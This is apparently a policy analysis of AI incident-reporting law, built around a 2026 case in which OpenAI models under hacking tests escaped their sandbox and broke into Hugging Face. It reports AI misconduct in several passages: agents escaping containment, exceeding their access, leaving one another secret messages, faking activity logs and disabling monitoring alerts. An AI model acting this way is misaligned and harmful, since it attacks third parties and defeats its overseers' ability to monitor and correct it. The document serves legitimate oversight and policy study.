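### July 2026

On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions against it in a matter of hours. The company had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own.

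On July 20, OpenAI disclosed a separate incident in which an unreleased model had escaped from an isolated test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI had paused the model. The next day, it announced that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI had been measuring how good the models were at hacking. For the test, it had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face because, by OpenAI's account, they inferred that it might have the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to leave the environment or attack a real company.

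Two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent review in late August. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI gave the reviewers access voluntarily and set the terms. They could study only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Their report is therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of what OpenAI's staff knew and when, so nobody outside the company can confidently calculate the reporting delay.

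Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which autonomous agents had hijacked a German website.

### Why the state did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

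| What a developer must report | Does it require injury or damage? | The Hugging Face hack |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or their alteration or theft | Yes, death or bodily injury | No known injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true | Yes, on a very large scale | No known harm near that scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Yes, death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there were no known injuries |
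| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No | Arguable |

Press accounts left out parts of the law's reporting rules. Developers must report deception even if nobody is hurt, but KQED reported that they must disclose only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law's exclusion for tests applies only to deception, and only when the developer designed the test "to elicit this behavior", but KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Property damage alone does not make a loss of control reportable unless it reaches the catastrophic scale, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, wrote that developers generally have to report a loss of control that leads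 to "injuries or damages".

The exclusion makes sense when a tester asks for the behaviour, because a report to the state that a model did what its tester asked would have limited value. In April, for example, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from a closed test system after a researcher challenged it to try. But OpenAI's test measured how well its models could hack, and nothing in the company's account suggests that the test was designed to find out whether they would deceive OpenAI.

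OpenAI arguably did have to report, because faking activity logs looks like an attempt to defeat monitoring. But the models were trying to cheat on a test, and it is debatable whether that showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the Act leaves open to interpretation. Snow testified before the independent review appeared, so he may not have known about the faked logs. Cal OES later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true, but it does not explain why the rule on deception did not apply.

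A later episode may fit that rule better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exclusion for tests would not apply. OpenAI may have filed a report about them, but the confidentiality rules would keep that report from the public.

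The developer is also the first to judge whether an incident qualifies, as DuPont was with its findings on PFOA. The Act gives Cal OES no power to investigate, so it would find it hard to discover a mistaken or self-serving decision. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### OpenAI's pauses and its call for a stronger law

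In August, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. It later reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

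These pauses probably reduced the danger, and OpenAI wrote that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop, what to fix and when to start again, and the September incident happened after it had begun strengthening its controls. When Waymo's first fix for its construction-zone fault also failed, the DMV could bar its cars from freeways, but nobody in California had comparable power over OpenAI.

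On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had lobbied against the year before. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes OpenAI's request that the framework "be amended to expand safeguards". OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents, such as break-ins to computer systems, during training and testing. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

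Darren Kimura, a technology executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, pointed out that smaller competitors may struggle to pay for such safeguards. That gives OpenAI a commercial reason to support them, but they could still be worthwhile, since monitoring might well have caught the July escape sooner. The proposal, as Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it, would add requirements for developers without giving the state a way to stop them.

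Another dispute concerned the duties that SB 53 already imposed. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI might have broken the law when it released its Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control", and had not done so. The allegation remains unproven, but if the commitment was part of OpenAI's framework, breaking it could lead to a penalty of up to $1 million.

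### The investigation and the lawsuit

By early September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation into the hack. He already had some leverage over OpenAI. In 2025 he had cleared the company's restructuring under a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a Politico report in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks.

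Bonta then served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The Law360 headline *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* indicates that other authorities had already subpoenaed the company. Members of Congress had also asked OpenAI for key records, with little success.

On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards, tested them in an environment it knew to be flawed, and misled the public about its security. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

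The complaint described in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications.

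OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. It said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support OpenAI's point that the problem is not unique to it, but they do not show whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions or answered the subpoenas properly.

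The lawsuit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair and unlawful business practices, and on public nuisance law, which Bonta argues covers practices that endanger the public and critical infrastructure. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the risky ones and repay money people lost because of them.

The state also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, and the total will depend on how the court counts violations. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each customer as a violation, the penalty would be $2.5 billion.

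These laws are broad enough to cover conduct that nobody had in mind when they were written, and a court order could restrict OpenAI in ways that SB 53 cannot. But Bonta first has to persuade a judge that the laws apply to AI testing and that OpenAI broke them. Unless a judge intervenes earlier, OpenAI can keep training and testing models during the case, just as a carmaker can keep selling a car while NHTSA tries to prove a defect.

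### What each law contributed

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face announces the intrusion (July 16, 2026) | OpenAI announces that its models caused it (July 21) | 5 days |
| OpenAI's announcement (July 21) | California sues (November 16) | Almost 4 months |
| OpenAI's announcement (July 21) | First binding restriction | None known after more than 4 months |

OpenAI disclosed its role quickly once Hugging Face had gone public, but SB 53 does not seem to be the reason, since by the state's reading the law did not require a report. OpenAI had other reasons to come forward, as Hugging Face was already investigating and might have traced the attack. If the models had failed to break into anything, or had attacked a company that didn't notice, the public might never have heard about the escape. The alleged 80 losses of control suggest that most such events stayed private.

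Because of SB 53, the Midas Project could compare OpenAI's published promises with what it released, and legislators could ask why the state's definition of a critical safety incident did not cover the country's first disclosed cyberattack by escaped AI models. Cal OES might also have learned something about OpenAI's unreleased models from the quarterly summaries before July. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether they contained a useful warning or whether anyone acted on one.

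Bonta's older powers contributed more. If the complaint is accurate, the investigation produced the figure of more than 80 incidents, which no SB 53 report had made public. Even so, Bonta could not be sure OpenAI had disclosed everything. EPA had the same problem in 1997, when DuPont gave it an incomplete answer about PFOA.

The lack of a restriction is not necessarily a failure. As far as anyone knows, the hack injured nobody, and OpenAI paused some of its work, probably sooner than a court would have ordered. A regulator with the power to halt training might have decided that those pauses were enough. But California could not make that decision, so the safety of the next test depended mostly on OpenAI's judgement.

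Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Its audits might have found weaknesses in the test environment, especially if the auditors had examined how OpenAI ran tests with the usual filters off. The kill switch would have been less useful, because somebody has to notice an escape before they can use the switch. Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

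### Pressure to change the law

The legislature does not appear to have amended SB 53 since passing it. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety recommendations. At an oversight hearing on October 27, Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills for the next session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Anthropic had written to Newsom that month, arguing that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks.

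Lawmakers have also proposed a stronger version of the audits that legislators cut from SB 53. In December, PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported that they wanted to station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models.

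## AI reporting duties in US federal and European law

The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill in Congress, would stop states such as California from requiring auditors inside AI companies. It would also let the US government suspend a dangerous AI model, which California cannot do under SB 53.

An earlier federal reporting duty began with a 2023 executive order and ended when a new president revoked the order. The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires companies to report their most powerful models and any serious incidents, and since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand evidence from a developer, test its model, and restrict or recall it.

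### The 2023 reporting duty

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training the most powerful AI models. An executive order instructs federal agencies but cannot create new powers over companies, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act. Congress passed that law in 1950, during the Korean War, to help the government obtain military supplies. Section 705 of the act lets the government gather information about American industry, by subpoena if necessary.

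The duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, how they secured it, and who held the model's parameters. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

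In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. A company would have told the bureau whether it was doing a qualifying training run or planned one within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

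A company that decided in February to start a qualifying run in August would have notified the bureau after the quarter ended in March and answered questions in May or June. Officials would therefore have known about its security and test plans before training began, but neither the order nor the proposed rule would have let them delay the run, require better security or stop the model's release. This was a disclosure-only regime, although the subpoena power behind it was stronger than anything SB 53 gives California's emergency office.

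President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. He did not need a vote in Congress or a finding that the reports were useless. The bureau never finished the rule.

A finished rule would have lasted somewhat longer, because an agency normally has to propose a repeal and consider public comments. A statute is even harder to repeal. Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory by statute, and it has survived since the 1980s even though one administration weakened it. Section 705 could still support a new reporting duty, but using a military supply law to monitor AI safety was always open to legal challenge.

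### Who would report under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, said incidents like that week's escape from a developer's testing environment "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

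HB9925 is still only a bill. The House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. A sponsor will have to reintroduce any bill that does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

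The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, divides developers into three tiers. A company in a higher tier also has the duties of the tiers below.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents |
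| Large | Over the past three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government, pay for a yearly independent audit and report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over the past three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organisation to assess its safety measures continuously |

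The spending test matters because a well-funded company can train a powerful model before it has much revenue. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so such a company could avoid them. The FRONTIER Act would also have a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. SB 53 has no equivalent provision.

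The bill uses the same four kinds of critical safety incident as SB 53, but with fewer conditions. Developers would have to report loss of control of a frontier model or theft of its parameters even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the Hugging Face attack. The deadline would be 72 hours after the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

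Like the five-day deadline for car defects, the 72-hour deadline starts only when the company learns of an incident. A developer that monitors its models badly could miss an escape and owe no report. The bill also does not define "loss of control". A model that breaks out of a test environment would presumably count, and one that ignores an instruction to stop and finishes its task thirty seconds later might too. Developers would probably disagree about how many events of the second kind they had to report.

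### The emergency power

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, and it defines an imminent one loosely, as "present or impending". The Secretary might not have to show that a disaster was about to happen, only that a foreseeable and material risk of one already existed. A court might read "imminent" more strictly.

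The Secretary would usually start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time.

If the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1, it takes effect immediately. The developer has until March 11 to request a hearing, and if it does so on that day, the Secretary must decide by April 10. The provisional order expires after 45 days, on April 15. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding that explains the facts and reasons. The final order lasts 90 days, until mid-July, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new written finding. A final order and three full renewals would last 360 days in total and require four written findings.

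At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. This is a light burden, especially since the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses, would judge whether it had been met. Until a final order was issued, courts could block a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. A developer could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

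Those terms avoid most of the obstacles that defeated EPA's asbestos ban. EPA had to meet the stricter "substantial evidence" standard and show that no milder rule would be enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue an order even if the developer could correct the problem another way. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted separately, and wilful violations could lead to ten years in prison.

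The power could also lead to costly mistakes. If a provisional order kept a model off the market for the full 45 days on evidence that turned out to be weak, a developer earning $50 million a day from the model would lose $2.25 billion. The bill limits this risk by barring the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order on the same facts. The Secretary would also have to lift an order once the danger had passed and respond within 14 days to a developer's request to lift it.

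This power puts the burden of proof on the government, since the Secretary would have to find again every 90 days that the model was dangerous. Under California's driverless permit system, by contrast, Waymo has to convince the DMV that its cars are safe. The difference may be smaller in practice, because an order must state what would end it, and a developer that wanted the order lifted would have a strong reason to supply the evidence.

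The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised orders under old laws such as the Defense Production Act. But if a Secretary refused to act, other agencies could not use their own powers on the same grounds.

### Would the government learn enough to use it?

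Critics' main complaints about the bill are that it creates no investigative power, imposes no general duty to pass alarming reports to the person who can act on them, and provides no budget. Each complaint is at least partly right.

The bill gives the Under Secretary no subpoena power and no general right to demand a developer's records. An incident report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies and state whether it involved internal use. Any further reporting requirements depend on later regulations. For the two lower tiers, the government would have little information beyond what companies and their auditors chose to write down.

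The Under Secretary would have more access to the very large developers. Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, each of them hires a verification organisation that can see unredacted records and systems and talk to staff. The organisation must report to the Under Secretary at least every six months, at the same time as it reports to the developer. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, including after an incident, and ask for the unredacted report and the material behind it. These provisions give the Under Secretary an indirect power to investigate. If a company such as OpenAI gave an incomplete account of an escape, the Under Secretary could send in a verifier to check.

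The bill's value depends on the verifiers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that it draws on the expertise of private specialists while the Commerce Department sets the licensing criteria. Regulators can lack such expertise. NHTSA's defects office, for example, had nobody trained to interpret its statistics. However, developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, who might hesitate to upset a client. Verifiers would have some reason to be careful, because the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected. The bill weakens that incentive by making verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

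These checks would also take time to start. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would then have up to a year to engage a verifier after the first suitable one received a licence. Even if the department met its deadline and licensed a verifier the same day, some developers might not have one for eighteen months. The emergency power has no such delay, so until then the Secretary could suspend a model but would have few independent ways to learn that it was dangerous.

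The complaint about passing reports on is also mostly right. The Under Secretary must review every incident report a developer files but does not have to send any to the Secretary. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only very large developers have verifiers. After a referral, the Secretary must consider an emergency order but can decide against one without giving a reason.

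A duty to pass on reports would matter less than it did at EPA. EPA's notices covered thousands of chemicals, while the Under Secretary would deal with a few companies and work in the same department as the Secretary. Still, NHTSA's crash investigators and defects office were in the same agency, and a report linking the GM ignition switch to airbag failure never got a proper review.

The bill provides no money for the new office, though it lets the Under Secretary charge large developers fees to cover only the cost of registering them. Congress often creates an office in one law and funds it in another, so the money could still come later. But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office", and the record of other regulators makes that a reasonable worry. The critique also notes that the Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold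 but not lower it. If better methods produced dangerous models with less computation, only Congress could bring them under the law.

Developers must also report incidents far less serious than the dangers that justify an emergency order. Suppose a model escapes repeatedly and breaks into small companies' computers, but nobody can show that it might kill 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. The developer would have to report every escape, but the Secretary could not suspend the model.

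Large developers would have to follow their own safety frameworks, and the Attorney General could help fill this gap by asking a court to make them comply. If a developer had promised in its framework to stop testing after an escape, a judge could enforce that promise. This would be slower than an emergency order and would depend on how much the developer had promised, so the Under Secretary's minimum requirements are important.

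### Other proposals in Congress

None of the rival federal proposals is law either. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), drafted in June, would require developers to report a near miss if a serious incident was reasonably likely and was avoided only for reasons unrelated to their safeguards, such as luck or a user's lack of skill.

For example, a model might give someone working instructions for a dangerous pathogen, and the person might then fail to grow it. The FRONTIER Act would probably not require a report, because the developer kept control of the model and nobody was harmed. The near-miss rule would require one if the developer found out. Such reports are valuable because they can reveal a failed safeguard before anyone is hurt, although developers would have a good deal of discretion in deciding what was "reasonably likely".

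Senate Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a stronger bill, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court.

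The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models, which could give officials direct knowledge of a model before its release. The FRONTIER Act instead relies mainly on reports from developers and private verifiers.

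The federal bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted in December also include a proposal for full licensing, which would most clearly shift the burden of proof to developers.

### What Europe requires

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can perform many different tasks, and imposes extra duties on those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

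Under Article 55, developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. These duties have applied since August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then.

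The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later, on August 2, 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a developer and fine the developer for an incomplete or misleading answer. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access to the model, including its source code if the Commission asks for it.

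The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It does not have to wait for the developer to report an incident. If EPA had been able to inspect DuPont's files in the same way in 1997, it might not have had to accept the company's incomplete answer about PFOA.

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. California's maximum is much lower, at $1 million per violation.

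The Commission has to justify a restriction, and the company can challenge it in the EU's courts. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if the Commission's evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 requires only that a recall be necessary and appropriate, so nobody yet knows how much evidence the courts will expect. But the Commission can fine a developer for withholding information, which makes it harder for developers to benefit from the regulator's ignorance, as chemical companies could under the old American law.

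The European power has weaknesses too. Article 93 deals with a model's availability on the market, so it gives the Commission no clear way to stop training or purely internal use, both of which the FRONTIER Act would cover. Article 93 also has no equivalent of the 45-day provisional order and sets no deadline for the Commission to decide. An investigation that starts with document requests and moves on to an evaluation could easily take many months.

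The Commission has had these powers only since August 2026, too short a time to show whether they work. By comparison, NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot took more than two years and ended in one of the agency's largest software recalls.

### What counts as a serious incident in Europe

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. On a narrow reading, a company has nothing to report until the harm has happened. For example, a model could escape, copy itself to another computer and be caught an hour later without causing a serious incident.

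The definition also refers to an AI "system", meaning a product such as a chatbot, although Article 55 applies to developers of the underlying models. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A developer could therefore argue that the Act did not cover an unreleased model's escape from a test.

There is a good case for reading the reporting duty to cover more than actual injuries. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the AI Office can hardly check that they do so if they report only injuries. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes the broader reading. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of the model's role. The code expressly includes cyberattacks and cases where a model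 copies its own parameters to an outside computer. Companies have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other serious harms.

The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined. A company that has not signed can comply in another way and defend a narrower definition. The Commission can use its other powers to ask about an unreported incident, but only after it hears about the incident from someone else.

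### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The bill that legislators passed would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the bill closer to California's law. The 2025 text published by the New York State Senate defined a safety incident as one that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". That wording would have covered many near misses, because it required evidence of risk rather than an injury.

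Illinois legislators passed a frontier model bill, SB 315, in the weeks before Obernolte and Trahan published their first draft in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act describe it as closely related to the California and New York laws.

| Law or bill | What triggers a report | Deadline | Investigative power | Power to restrict | Burden of proof |
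|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | A current or planned training run above 10^26 operations | Every quarter, under the proposed rule | Subpoenas under the Defense Production Act | None | None, because there was no power to restrict |
| FRONTIER Act (only a bill) | A critical safety incident, including any loss of control | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | No subpoenas, but extra assessments of very large developers | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | The Secretary must show adequate evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk |
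| EU AI Act (in force) | Training above 10^25 operations, or a serious incident | Two weeks for training; "without undue delay" for incidents | Demand documents, evaluate the model and obtain access to it | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the market | The Commission must justify the measure |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A safety incident | 72 hours | Oversight by a new state office | None | The attorney general must prove a violation |

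### Should federal law override the states?

The FRONTIER Act would preempt state law by barring states from imposing their own duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the Act's targets.

Supporters argue that developers need one set of rules. A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so it gains little from reporting the same escape to several states with different definitions and deadlines. Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, warned of a "fifty-state patchwork". The strictest large state could also set policy for the whole country, although people elsewhere never voted for its legislators. The federal bill is also stronger in some important ways than the state laws it would replace, since it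 would require more incident reports than California does and add an emergency power that California and New York lack.

History supports the opponents, because federal regulators have often been slow and states have sometimes moved first. California restricted phthalates in toys a year before Congress did, and at oil refineries, state targets for toxic emissions seem to have achieved more than federal disclosure alone. If Congress overrode the states and the new Commerce office was then underfunded or its leader preferred not to act, no state could compensate with stricter reporting rules.

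The scope of preemption has already changed. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports the opposite complaint from some in the industry, who objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

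The July bill overrides fewer kinds of state law, but the override has no end date. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, welcomed the change and called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far.

States would keep some important powers. They could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, so California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, could probably continue. They could also protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue developers that broke the reporting rules.

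But the bill would stop states from trying to reduce catastrophic risk by requiring developers to obtain certification or "other approval" before training or releasing a model. A state therefore could not require a permit for frontier models like the one California requires for driverless cars. It is less clear whether a state could give an agency a separate power to suspend a dangerous model, because the three areas do not expressly include that power.

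The timing could also leave a gap in reporting duties. The bill doesn't delay preemption, so state laws would presumably be preempted as soon as the president signed it. The Under Secretary would then have up to 180 days to set up the incident reporting system, and large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. For several months, a developer whose model escaped might not have to tell either the state or the federal government. Congress could fix this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

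A more basic compromise would make the federal rules a minimum and let states add to them. Developers would lose the single standard they want, but a weak federal office would do less damage. With an expiry date like the one in the June draft, Congress would instead have to decide after three years whether the federal system had worked well enough to keep blocking state rules.

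## Design features that would let AI training disclosures lead to action

Whether Congress or the states end up overseeing AI developers, they will face problems that have already delayed action on chemicals, medicines and cars.

| Case | Reporting delay | Action delay | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | None that mattered, because EPA already knew | 45 years from the start of EPA's work to the 2024 ban | The first ban did not survive in court |
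| PFOA | 19 years 9 months | 23 years 1 month to national drinking water limits | DuPont stayed silent, and EPA then relied on voluntary action |
| GenX | None known | More than 15 years from the first notice to EPA's assessment | EPA overlooked the notices |
| Vioxx | 3 months | No binding restriction in the 4 years 3 months before Merck withdrew it | FDA could not order a warning or a trial |
| Ephedra | 5 years 3 months | 6 years 10 months from FDA's first proposal to the ban | Metabolife hid complaints, and FDA had to prove the danger |
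| GM ignition switch | About 20 months | 10 years 5 months from the first complaint to the recall | NHTSA never put the evidence together |
| Cruise | 11 days | 11 days | None, once the DMV had the full video |
| OpenAI's escaped models | Unknown | No known restriction after more than 4 months | California required no report and had no power to halt the work |

The delays can be compared only roughly because they start from different kinds of event. But different steps failed in different cases, so a law that fixes only one step may achieve little. If each of the six steps from danger to restriction works 80% of the time, making one perfect raises the chance of a restriction from 26% to only 33%. Improving all six to 95% raises it to about 74%.

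### What should trigger a report

SB 53 mostly requires a report after a death or an injury. If near misses and alarming test results also counted, the reporting period would start while there was still time to prevent harm. Ball's draft bill required a report when a model crossed a danger threshold set by its developer.

The Hugging Face attack gives some idea of how much time an earlier trigger could save. OpenAI's agents had been passing messages and reaching the internet through an internal service for managing software packages. The service failed on July 4, and OpenAI began a security response the next day, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If staff had realised on July 5 that models had escaped, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by July 8, eight days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

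Officials would receive more reports, but probably few enough to read. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If five developers each reported 80 such events a year, officials would get about eight reports a week. A bigger problem is that a developer could avoid reporting bad results by testing less, so the law would have to require tests at fixed points. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report certain test scores after each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

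The law also has to define which models it covers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that training compute worked well as a measure while companies improved their models mainly through larger pretraining runs, in which a model first learns from a huge body of text. Regulators could watch the few companies with enough chips and roughly predict what the next model could do. Caputo warned that this would become harder as companies relied more on other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

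Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A company can therefore count as a frontier developer under SB 53 because it once trained a larger model, yet have no duty to report incidents involving most of its current models.

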